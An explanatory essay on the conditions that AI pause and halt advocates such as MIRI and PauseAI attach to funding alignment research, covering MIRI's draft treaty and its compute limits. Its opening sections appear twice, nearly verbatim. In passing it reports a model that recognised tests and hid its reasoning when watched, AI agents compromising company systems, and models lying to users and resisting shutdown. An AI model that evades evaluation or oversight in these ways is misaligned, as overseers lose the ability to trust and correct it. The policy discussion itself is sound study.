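# The conditions pause and halt advocates attach to funding AI alignment research

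## Who asks for a pause or halt, and what endorsing alignment funding can mean

AI alignment research is work on making an AI system reliably pursue what its designers or users intend. Governments, charities and AI companies all fund it, and few people who worry about advanced AI object to the goal. But some of the most worried want AI development stopped for years or possibly decades, and they attach conditions to their support for alignment funding. These conditions concern what governments do at the same time, who pays the researchers, what kind of work is funded and what happens to the results.

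### Alignment, capabilities and spillover

One simple alignment problem is how to make an AI system let people switch it off. A system that pursues almost any goal has a reason to resist shutdown, because it achieves nothing once it is off. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, have looked for ways to specify a system's goals so that it shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, does not try to stop anyone pressing it, and builds the same behaviour into any new system it creates. They call a system that cooperates with such correction "corrigible", and the *Research* page on MIRI's website still lists the corrigibility paper first among its alignment papers.

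Capabilities research lets AI systems do more, or do the same with less computing power. The standard example is the Transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models. In its policy proposal, the campaign group PauseAI (2024) credits the Transformer with enabling virtually all recent progress in AI.

Safety research and capabilities research are hard to separate. Interpretability research, for instance, tries to explain what happens inside a trained model. Someone who can see how a model reaches its answers is better able to catch it deceiving people, but also to train a smarter one. When safety research makes AI systems more capable, the effect is called capabilities spillover. People disagree about how much of it occurs in practice. In *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* (2026), a MIRI employee writing in a personal capacity about a conference of pause campaigners thinks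 that much of interpretability advances capabilities very little, and that the understanding gained is probably worth it even where it does.

People also define "alignment" differently. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses the word for research on AI that follows human intent, avoids harmful side effects and stays under human oversight, including the systems people use now. MIRI reserves it for the problem of building and deploying smarter-than-human AI without a catastrophe on the scale of extinction. A grant that makes a chatbot better at following instructions counts as alignment under AISI's definition but may not address MIRI's problem at all, so two people can both favour "funding alignment" and support almost none of the same grants.

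### MIRI

MIRI has changed its mind about research several times. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000 to reach smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence brings greater morality. He came to think that assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. From 2013 it concentrated on "agent foundations", the mathematical theory of how an idealised reasoner should form beliefs and make decisions. From 2017 it concentrated on a more engineering-heavy programme. In December 2020 Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, wrote that the 2017 push had "largely failed".

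The bigger change came in 2023. As MIRI (2024) explained in its *Mission and Strategy Update*, the institute now pursues three objectives:

- **Policy:** raise the probability that the major governments agree to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. The halt would last until humanity understands the relevant phenomena far better than it does now, and until it can keep such systems out of the hands of malicious or incautious people.
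- **Communications:** explain MIRI's picture of the situation to a broad audience, especially where speaking openly makes a subject easier for others to discuss.
- **Research:** keep up a portfolio that includes technical alignment work as well as studies that support the other two objectives.

MIRI expected to prioritize policy and communications over research from then on, for two reasons. It had become less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected. The public and policymakers had also proved more receptive to talk of extinction than MIRI had thought possible. Still, MIRI described its policy efforts as "very unlikely to save us" and chose them because every other plan it knew of looked worse.

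Lisa Thiergart, then on MIRI's staff, dissented in a footnote to the announcement. She thought research was MIRI's greater comparative advantage in the medium to long term, and wanted more empirical researchers and more technical work in support of safety standards. A reader commenting on the announcement disputes the pessimism more directly. The reader guesses that only ten to twenty people had ever developed original approaches to alignment, many of them with similar assumptions, and argues that their lack of success is therefore weak evidence that the problem is out of reach. The reader compares them to physicists, who spent decades looking for the ether before Einstein dropped the idea of absolute rest. I find the comparison fair, but it shows only that a breakthrough is possible, and MIRI's case depends on whether one will come before superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than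 humans at all cognitive tasks).

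## Who asks for a pause or halt, and what endorsing alignment funding can mean

AI alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably pursue what their designers or users intend. Governments, charities and AI companies all fund it, and few people who worry about advanced AI object to the goal. But some of the most worried want AI development itself stopped for years, possibly decades. Their support for alignment funding depends on what governments do at the same time, who pays the researchers, what kind of work is funded and what happens to the results.

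### Alignment, capabilities and spillover

One simple alignment problem is getting an AI system to accept being shut down. A system that pursues almost any goal has a reason to resist, because it achieves nothing once it is off. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, have looked for ways to specify a system's goals so that it shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to stop anyone pressing it, and builds the same behaviour into any new system it creates. They call a system that cooperates with such correction "corrigible", and MIRI's *Research* web page still lists the corrigibility paper first among its alignment papers.

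Capabilities research makes AI systems able to do more, or to do the same with less computing power. The standard example is the Transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models. In its policy proposal, the campaign group PauseAI (2024) credits it with enabling virtually all recent progress in AI.

Safety research is hard to separate from research that makes AI systems more capable. Interpretability research, for instance, tries to work out what is going on inside a trained model. Understanding how a model reaches its answers makes it easier to catch the model deceiving people, and also easier to train a smarter one. People disagree about how much safety research advances capabilities, an effect called capabilities spillover. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* (2026), written in a personal capacity by someone from MIRI about a conference of pause campaigners, suggests that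 much of interpretability advances capabilities very little, and that the understanding is probably worth having even where it does advance them.

Organisations also define "alignment" differently. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses the word for research on making AI follow human intent, avoid harmful side effects and stay under human oversight, including the systems people use now. MIRI reserves it for the problem of building and deploying smarter-than-human AI without a catastrophe on the scale of extinction. A grant to make a chatbot better at following instructions counts as alignment under the British definition but may not address MIRI's problem. Two people who both favour "funding alignment" can therefore support almost entirely different grants.

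### MIRI

MIRI has changed its approach to research several times. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000 to reach smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because he assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. He came to think this was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. From 2013 it concentrated on "agent foundations", the mathematical theory of how an idealised reasoner should form beliefs and make decisions, and from 2017 it concentrated on a programme with more engineering. In December 2020 Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, wrote that the 2017 push had "largely failed".

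The bigger change came in 2023, and MIRI (2024) described it in a strategy update with three objectives. The policy objective is to make it more likely that the major governments agree to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI until humanity understands the relevant phenomena far better and can keep such systems out of the hands of malicious or incautious people. The communications objective is to explain MIRI's picture of the situation to a broad audience, especially where speaking openly makes a subject easier for others to discuss. The research objective is to maintain a portfolio that includes technical alignment work and studies that support the other two objectives.

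MIRI expected to prioritize policy and communications over research from then on, because it had less hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time and because the public and policymakers had been more receptive to talk of extinction than it had expected. It thought its policy efforts were "very unlikely to save us" but chose them because every other plan it knew of looked worse. Alignment research, once MIRI's main business, is now "a fairly small part" of what it does.

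Lisa Thiergart of MIRI recorded her dissent in a footnote to the announcement. She thought research was the institute's greater comparative advantage in the medium to long term, and wanted more empirical researchers and more technical work in support of safety standards. A reader's comment under the announcement disputes the institute's pessimism. The reader guessed that only ten to twenty people had ever developed original approaches to alignment, many of them from similar assumptions, and argued that their lack of success is therefore weak evidence that the problem is out of reach. The comment compares them to physicists, who spent decades looking for the ether before Einstein dropped the idea of absolute rest. The comparison is fair, but it shows only that a sudden breakthrough is possible. MIRI's case depends on whether one will arrive before superintelligence, meaning AI substantially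 smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

The demand for a halt depends partly on that estimate. Another participant in the same discussion, who writes of MIRI as "we", was comfortable with the premise that nobody will solve alignment in time, and added that without it they would be "much less gung-ho about government intervention". Anyone more optimistic about alignment research therefore has less reason to want a halt.

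### PauseAI and PauseAI US

PauseAI is a grassroots campaign, not a research body. Joep Meindertsma founded it in Utrecht in May 2023 and, according to PauseAI's *About Us*, it began with a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. In 2026, da Rui and Maxime Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, wrote in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* that the group was present in more than 15 countries and had had about $600,000 in total resources since 2023. Its protests are still small. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* estimated 300 people at the peak of a London march that PauseAI helped organise in February 2026. Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* reported hundreds at a later one, after AI agents had compromised parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems in July.

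PauseAI calls on governments to sign a treaty for "a pause on the training of the most powerful general AI systems", to last "until we know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control". An earlier version called the pause "temporary". PauseAI explained why it had cut the word in a 2025 newsletter that also announced funding from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology. Some readers had taken "temporary" as a prediction that the world would learn to build such systems safely quite soon, which PauseAI did not want to predict. It said its position had always been that nobody should race to build more powerful AI while the alignment problem remains unsolved, however long that takes. The 2024 proposal also allows that the problem may be unsolvable, in which case PauseAI would never permit the training of such systems.

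PauseAI calls for a "pause" and MIRI for a "halt". MIRI's word suggests something longer, an internationally enforced stop to progress toward superintelligence that could last decades. But without the word "temporary", a pause differs less from a halt than it sounds. Both groups would lift the stop when people know enough, and neither names a date. PauseAI also wants democratic control of the result. Da Rui and Fournes write that the pause is a means of preventing catastrophe, and that PauseAI would back a better one if it appeared.

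PauseAI US is a separate organisation. Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, identifies Holly Elmore as its founder and executive director. PauseAI US says it demands a pause on frontier AI development "until it is safe to proceed", and Elmore adds a requirement for "representative oversight" in her Future of Life Institute profile, *Holly Elmore*. The demand is close to PauseAI's, and *About Us* lists PauseAI US among the national chapters. But da Rui and Fournes call it a distinct entity with a different leadership team and approach, and in 2026 PauseAI formally withdrew its endorsement of that leadership. A volunteer posted the email announcing this on the forum LessWrong, under the title *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*. PauseAI objected to attacks on people's character, which it considers incompatible with its commitment to nonviolence. Several commenters who dislike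 Elmore's manner still thought that was a strange definition of nonviolence. Since PauseAI withdrew its endorsement, remarks by Elmore or her staff about alignment research are no longer evidence of what PauseAI thinks, if they ever were.

Many supporters of a pause may well have no opinion on alignment funding. Elmore describes her movement as a coalition of all types of people who think a pause would be good, and the London marchers Transformer interviewed included people worried about jobs, art and the effect of AI tools on thinking.

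### Five things "support" can mean

A group can support alignment research by paying for it. MIRI still does this by employing researchers, though on a reduced scale. PauseAI instead spends its money on building a movement.

A group can instead ask governments to pay. Britain already does so through UK AISI's Alignment Project, a grant programme launched in July 2025 that has made its first 60 awards and brought its total funding to £27 million. Its backers include Anthropic, which builds some of the most capable AI models, and Amazon's cloud business, so even a government scheme can mix public and industry money. PauseAI's 2024 proposal doesn't ask governments to fund this research. It would create an international safety agency with power to approve or refuse large training runs, and the closest it comes to research policy is to provide for periodic meetings on the progress of AI safety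 research. PauseAI wants the pause to end only when people know how to build these systems safely, which requires research. It seems reasonable to infer that PauseAI expects that research to happen, but the proposal doesn't specify who would pay for it.

PauseAI US seems to cautiously welcome some safety research without paying for it, which is a weaker attitude than endorsing funding. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* reports that the talking points for volunteers at the group's 2026 conference included "We cautiously support some technical safety work." The talking points also ruled out working with AI companies, on the grounds that people inside them are too vulnerable to industry capture. A comment under the post offers two reasons for the caution: some safety work is capabilities research under another name, and some depends so heavily on the companies for computing power and access to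 models that the companies can steer it toward their own purposes.

One reader called the cautious position "insane", arguing that AI companies will keep improving their models whether or not worried individuals hold back, since plenty of researchers see no danger and hardware gets cheaper every year. The reader thought only an international agreement could stop them, so alignment work is worth doing even if it helps capabilities a little, and bad alignment research is bad because it fails at alignment. The post's writer accepted part of this, supporting many forms of alignment work and expecting most of them to fail without doing much harm, but opposed attempts to automate AI research itself, which seem to help capabilities overwhelmingly and alignment only slightly. The two disagree less than their tone suggests, mainly about how much of the work now labelled "safety" resembles such automation.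 That is hard to settle in general because it depends on the particular grants.

A group may also permit alignment research under a halt without promoting it. A treaty against training more powerful systems could still allow people to prove theorems or examine existing models, and MIRI's draft treaty would leave today's safe AI applications in use. Elmore's own opinion fits here better than under "welcome". In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, a post addressed to the effective altruism movement, she writes that the only meaningful technical safety work will come after capabilities are paused and an outside regulator has real power. If she is right, a grant for such work today would achieve little, whoever receives it.

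Finally, a person can oppose alignment research, at least for now. MIRI's 2024 update says that Soares and Yudkowsky believe humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of cognitive ability. They would rather see people enhance human intelligence first, for example by uploading (running a human mind on a computer), and leave alignment to the smarter people who result. MIRI, which employs them both, kept research among its three objectives, so its policy can't be inferred from their views.

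### The four conditions

Between full support and outright opposition, four conditions recur in what these groups and people close to them write:

1. Money for alignment should come alongside binding limits on AI development, meaning restrictions that are legally enforceable and do not rest on a company's promise.
2. Researchers and funders should be independent of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general models: free of their money, employment, equity and model access, and of any veto over publication.
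3. Theory, and the study of models that already exist, should come before work that needs larger models.
4. Researchers should hold back results that would help others build more capable systems.

Neither MIRI nor either PauseAI organisation presents these four conditions as a single policy. The combined list is an inference from scattered papers, policies and posts, and an organisation may hold one condition firmly without addressing another.

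The sources also differ in authority. MIRI's three objectives and PauseAI's one-sentence demand are official positions. Elmore's remark about work after a pause is her personal opinion, although she runs an organisation, and the "cautiously support" line comes from one attendee's account of a workshop. Below, "policy" means something an organisation has adopted or published as its own, individuals' opinions appear under their names, and "inference" means a conclusion that goes beyond what the organisations or individuals have written.

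## Binding limits on AI development alongside the funding

People who want alignment funding to come with legal limits mainly argue that alignment research will probably not be finished before someone builds superintelligence, even with a bigger budget. They expect the research to take many years, and they think AI capabilities are improving too quickly to allow that long. Anyone who accepts this may also worry that governments will fund research to put off the limits. This worry is an inference with much less support than the argument about time, which MIRI's staff have published.

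### The argument from time

The fullest version is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty with commentary by MIRI's technical governance team. Automated training sets the hundreds of billions of numerical weights that determine a modern AI's behaviour. Developers cannot tell from those weights what the system will pursue, or adjust them by hand to give it a particular goal. They have also failed at problems that should be far easier than aligning a superintelligence. When the MIRI team wrote, users could still get models to produce what developers had tried to block by rewording their requests, and models still exploited loopholes in their tasks and lied to users.

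More money would let more people work on alignment at once, but it would do less to speed up steps that have to happen in order, such as trying a method, finding out how it fails and trying again. One condition the MIRI team suggests for ending a halt is an alignment field with a years-long record of success, which would take years to build whatever the budget. It is fairly safe to infer from this condition that money can speed up the work only so far.

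Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is more hopeful about how much time the work needs. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and says that slowing down for "even an extra year or two", and spending that time on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, disagrees in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. He does not think anyone is a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even allowing for the companies' plans to have AI speed up the safety research. Neither man offers a measurement, but Amodei's estimate supports more of the argument than it undercuts, because he is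 also asking for more time.

Because experts disagree so widely about how hard alignment is, Scher and colleagues would plan for a long halt and end it early if the problem turned out to be easy. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might still be too short. Governments can end a halt early, but they could not undo a misaligned superintelligence. This is a good argument about irreversible mistakes, but a halt also has drawbacks, many of which the MIRI team lists: the forgone benefits of more capable AI, the costs to industry and financial markets, and the loss of America's technological lead. A reader who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a thousand could reasonably reject a long halt. The team replies that many experts put the chance of extinction at around 10%, and that no other industry would accept that risk.

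The argument also depends on capabilities arriving before alignment. The two have no common unit of progress, so "faster" can only mean arriving first. The MIRI team cites median forecasts between 2028 and 2033 for AI that automates AI research, after which systems might improve themselves to well beyond human level within months or a few years. In a later open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies state that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the systems.

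The careers charity 80,000 Hours describes a case of safety testing already falling short in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026). About half the time, OpenAI's model Astra could tell that researchers were testing it, so its good behaviour in those tests proved little. When the researchers told Astra that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote down much less of it. The testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. This is only one model, and OpenAI had earlier paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security. Still, the two main ways of checking a model, testing its behaviour and reading its reasoning, had both become less reliable as models became more capable, which the argument predicts.

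Forecasts of this kind can be badly wrong. If progress stalls well short of superintelligence, alignment researchers will have the time they need without a treaty. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk he gave in his own name, Scher (2025) answers by comparing the situation to driving towards a cliff edge in fog. The driver gets closer every second but does not know where the edge is, so braking early makes sense. The comparison rests on the claim that nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Stopping early would also require much less intrusive monitoring, because once someone has trained a dangerous system, governments would have to control how people run it as well as control training.

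Even if funding alone will not finish alignment research in time, the research might still be well worth funding, because it can lower the risk without being certain to succeed. Nobody knows how long the work will take. If superintelligence is five years away and alignment needs anywhere from three to 30 more years at the present rate, doubling the rate would still be too slow if the work needs 15 years, but it would be fast enough if the work needs between five and ten. It would also not require any government to agree to binding limits. The lack of time would therefore show that funding is not enough, but it would not be a reason to withhold funding unless the research also brings superintelligence closer or, as Holly Elmore of PauseAI US thinks, cannot be meaningful before a pause.

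Limits and funding also make each other more useful. In the 15-year case, governments would need to delay superintelligence by ten years if research continued at its present rate, but by only two and a half years if it went twice as fast. Without research, a halt could never meet its own conditions for ending, so it would be no better than research alone. This seems to me the best reason to want both.

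### Money in place of limits

The worry about substitution is that politicians under pressure to act on AI can announce a research programme, which costs little and offends nobody, and then treat the matter as dealt with. Public attention moves on, and the demand for limits becomes less urgent. This is plausible, but it is an inference from how politics often works, and neither MIRI nor PauseAI has shown that it has happened with alignment grants.

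Some evidence points the other way. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, lists a head of safety, Saachi Jain, and a former head of mission alignment, Joshua Achiam, among those who signed *Pacing the Frontier*. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes another signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, who compares the coming "intelligence explosion" to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wants coordination to slow down. Safety staff can be credible advocates for a slowdown, and funding more safety jobs could produce more of them. Which effect is larger probably depends on how a government presents the money. A minister who announces grants as a reason not to regulate does the harm the worry describes. The condition asks only that ministers announce grants together with limits, which avoids that harm.

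### MIRI's draft agreement

The draft treaty by MIRI's governance researchers is meant to prevent superintelligence until people can develop it safely. Article II defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector can test for that in advance, so the draft limits the total computation used in a training run, counted in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). Scher and colleagues would rather have limited what models can do, but chose computation because inspectors can measure it.

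The limits work as follows:

- **Above 10^24 FLOP**, the agreement prohibits training.
- **Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP**, developers must report a run before it starts and open their code and data to review. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing, and the developers may use only techniques from an approved list.
- **Below 10^22 FLOP**, developers need no approval.
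- **For further training of models that predate the agreement**, the ceiling is 10^23 FLOP. Many of those models are already on private computers, so governments cannot recall them, but they can try to prevent large modifications.

The prohibition starts at 10^24 FLOP, slightly below the frontier of 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and by the middle of that year between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24. People could keep using all of them. The MIRI team cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent for a ceiling below what countries already have, since its signatories scrapped dozens of large warships. PauseAI's 2024 proposal sets its limit ten times higher, at 10^25 FLOP, but it also covers any model with more than 10^12 parameters (adjustable weights) and any model developers expect to exceed GPT-4. A single country could enforce PauseAI's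 limit, although PauseAI wants every member of the United Nations to sign.

A ceiling on computation depends on control over chips. Under the MIRI team's proposal, governments would have 120 days from the agreement taking effect to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, Nvidia chips built for AI data centres, into a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hardly any private individuals own that many. At full speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and about two years to perform 10^24. Someone who kept just under the cluster limit could therefore break the training limit only very slowly.

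Inspectors at the monitored facilities would have to tell training apart from ordinary use. The chips in a large training run constantly exchange updates to the model, whereas chips that only run a finished model communicate far less. Slow cables between groups of chips would allow ordinary use but cripple training, at least until someone finds ways to train with less communication. Scher calls research on such verification early-stage and is unsure whether governments could find all the smaller data centres.

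The United States and China would lead the arrangement through an Executive Council, and each would have a veto. A technical body under the Council could grant exceptions for work such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, including some above the 10^24 ceiling. If delay posed a security risk, the technical body's head could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

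Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the restrictions and say the details are open to debate. These may include an alignment field with a years-long record of solving problems, an established consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a globally monitored project to develop AI with due caution. World leaders might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power.

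The first two suggestions are harder to satisfy than they look because the MIRI team expects the toughest alignment problems to appear only in much more advanced systems, which nobody may build during a halt. Researchers could succeed with weaker models for a decade and still not know whether their methods work on more advanced ones. The monitored project may be meant to address this by letting development resume in small steps that everyone can watch, though this is a guess.

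### Why a fixed limit weakens every year

Better algorithms let developers reach the same result with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the training computation needed for a given level of capability has fallen threefold a year. If that continued during a halt, a training run at the legal maximum of 10^24 FLOP would achieve after one year what takes 3 × 10^24 today. After five years the factor would be 3^5, or 243, and the same size of run would achieve what takes about 2.4 × 10^26 today.

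| Years after the limit takes effect | Training run today that a 10^24 FLOP run would match | Chips that would do the work of 16 H100s today |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 FLOP | 16 |
| 1 | 3 × 10^24 | 5.3 |
| 2 | 9 × 10^24 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 8.1 × 10^25 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10^26 | 0.07 |

In a little over two years, developers could legally train models equivalent to those trained with 10^25 FLOP, PauseAI's higher threshold. In a little over four years, runs of 10^22 FLOP, which need no approval, would match the runs that the treaty prohibits on its first day. By the third year, less than one H100 would do the work of the cluster that inspectors were originally watching for (last column).

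The coalition could respond by lowering the ceiling every year. To hold capabilities constant for five years, it would have to divide 10^24 by 243, which gives about 4 × 10^21 FLOP, an amount 16 H100s could perform in three days. Inspectors would then have to supervise university departments and small firms, and eventually people's own computers. The MIRI team doubts that anyone could monitor consumer machines and thinks it would be wrong to try. This is the main reason the draft limits research as well as computation, and even forbids governments to fund or publish certain work. Scher argues that if governments banned only larger training runs or only AI research, the other would keep progress going.

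Average rates of progress also hide sudden jumps. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Another such idea could arrive with little warning. A different approach to AI might need far less computation from the start, in which case a ceiling designed for today's methods would barely constrain it. PauseAI raised a similar worry in 2024, writing that a potentially superintelligent model might one day cost a few thousand dollars to train, and that governments should consider limiting advances in computer hardware.

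The threefold figure comes from years when companies could test ideas in ever larger training runs. Under a halt they would lose those tests and most of the commercial reason to look for improvements, so progress might slow even without a ban on research. The argument would still hold if progress slowed a fair amount. If efficiency only doubled each year, it would rise 32-fold in five years, and a legal run would match one of 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP, still about three times PauseAI's line. A fixed ceiling on computation therefore provides a delay of a few years, much less than the decades MIRI has in mind.

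### Getting states to sign, and to comply

Scher and colleagues concede that no government is ready to sign their agreement, and their plan depends on leaders changing their minds once they understand the danger. Events in 2026 give mixed evidence about whether they will. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter, *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), reports the launch of Team Human, a public movement that demands an international agreement to slow AI down. According to 80,000 Hours, two thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast. But Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown for fear of losing ground to China. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, which took Amodei's essay for an attempt to curb China's AI development.

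That Chinese reaction is weaker evidence about MIRI's draft than it might seem. Amodei wants to restrict the advanced chips and chipmaking equipment that China can buy, and any slowdown he supports must keep the United States and its allies ahead. MIRI's draft would make China a founding member with a veto. Beijing would have more reason to sign on those terms, but Washington would have less, since the MIRI team admits that the agreement would give up America's lead.

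Past treaties show that states sometimes restrain themselves. Scher cites nuclear arms control and the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, to show that binding limits on AI are not an absurd idea, but he acknowledges the differences. Governments own nuclear weapons, while private companies own most AI. The market for the ozone-damaging chemicals was about $10 billion, and Nvidia's shares alone were worth $4 trillion when he spoke. Market size and share value are different measures, but they give an idea of how much more money would go into lobbying against a halt.

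If a halt is unattainable, a group that refused to endorse any alignment funding until governments agreed to one would be refusing permanently, while research that might have helped went unfunded. Neither MIRI nor PauseAI seems to go that far, and MIRI still does some alignment research itself. The more sensible version of the condition is that governments should both agree to a halt and fund the research, and that funding alone meets only half of it. The MIRI team proposes reaching its agreement in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building between states, so a government could begin to meet the condition before the full treaty exists.

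If only some countries halt AI development, it can move to the others. The MIRI team estimates that if the United States stopped alone, it might gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If America and China stopped together without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. Amodei gives this problem as one reason for rejecting a stop. In the follow-up essay that Lifland quotes, he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and says that authoritarian states must not build AI first. He also expects great benefits from AI and believes companies can build it safely.

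MIRI replies that the halt should be global. Countries outside the agreement would lose access to AI chips and the equipment for making them. A country that kept going would face sanctions, and if those failed, other states could disrupt its project by stronger means. Scher adds that a misaligned superintelligence, unlike a nuclear weapon, would kill its builder too, so winning the race would bring no advantage. This gives governments that believe alignment is unsolved a powerful reason to stop. But a government that expects to keep control of its system will still see an enormous advantage in winning, so the treaty would depend on inspections and threats to restrain it.

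PauseAI's position on this is less settled. It says individual countries can and should pause now, especially the United States or even California by itself, but also that nobody can expect a country to risk its competitive advantage through a long pause while others continue. These statements are consistent only if the national pause is short and serves to start negotiations. Lifland recommends a similar sequence, in which the United States would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to convince China that it is serious, and then try very hard for an international deal. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American developers would resume, but as slowly as they could without losing.

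Secret projects are the hardest case for an agreement to handle. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 members, yet India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea still acquired nuclear weapons. With superintelligence, one failure could be catastrophic. Scher and colleagues hope that interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies could detect banned research, since probably no more than tens of thousands of people have the skills to do it. But Scher calls this one of the plan's weak points. Leaders who suspect a hidden project might have to choose between trusting the agreement and abandoning it to build superintelligence first. The draft agreement makes this situation less likely but cannot rule it out.

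This monitoring also gives governments powers they could abuse. The MIRI team responds that the present course is worse, because it could leave between one and ten people at a private company in control of superintelligence.

### What counts as binding

Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* gives a more detailed test of whether a limit is binding than legal enforceability alone. Its author used to negotiate agreements with companies for the US committee that reviews foreign investments, and the law requires those agreements to be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The statements that several companies and governments made about slowing AI during 2026 meet these requirements rather poorly. MIRI's draft and PauseAI's proposal predate all of these statements, so what follows about how either group would judge them is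 inference from those two documents.

Companies' promises are weak because a company that holds back can lose customers, investors and its best researchers to rivals. Axios describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which every company might prefer a general slowdown but each would lose too much by slowing down alone. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI's 2025 safety framework lets the company relax its safety requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. The people making the promises also have money at stake. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern may be genuine but notes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he asks whether the industry should police itself at all.

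In June, Anthropic called for a globally coordinated agreement to pause AI development temporarily, or at least slow it down, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026). In July, AI company employees, including Amodei, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. It does not ask the government to begin a slowdown. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the tools as something to use if a slowdown becomes necessary.

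MIRI's researchers would have reason to welcome the tools, because the agreement they propose depends on ways of checking how people use chips, and many of those are not ready. But Scher and colleagues reject the letter's plan to prepare now and slow down later if required, because nobody knows how to recognise the right moment before it has passed. PauseAI wants a treaty now and says individual countries need not wait for one. By either group's standard, the letter is useful preparation for a limit but does not impose one.

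Amodei's September essay proposes that outside evaluators work permanently inside each frontier company, with roughly the access of an employee. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and democratic governments would then seek global coordination. Amodei favours regulation, but because laws take time, he wants companies to begin voluntarily. According to The Indian Express, he clarified that pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress. Companies have since promised to admit the evaluators, who would help with verification, but they would verify whether a company follows its own practices. MIRI and PauseAI want a ceiling on what any company may train, which the essay does not include.

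On 29 September, six technology executives and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes its four layers of oversight: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor and an independent board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding". The signatories wrote that they "believe each company should" adopt the four layers. Homeland Security Newswire says a government lawyer would strike out that wording because nobody can show that a company has broken it. The signatories use "will" only where they promise to meet regularly.

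The accord also doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI. In Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked*, the psychologist Gary Marcus observes that it leaves out the pacing the same companies had called for a couple of weeks earlier. Even if Congress made every line of it law, companies could keep training larger models as fast as they liked, provided they audited themselves properly. A government that funded alignment research and cited the accord as its limit on development would not meet the condition.

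Amodei's follow-up essay, published at the end of November, is a harder case because it proposes legislation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists its five principles for legislation, which range from mandatory risk assessments to a speed limit on AI that improves AI. The government could block a model's release, as well as its training or use inside a company. Companies would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. These rules would be legally binding if Congress passed them.

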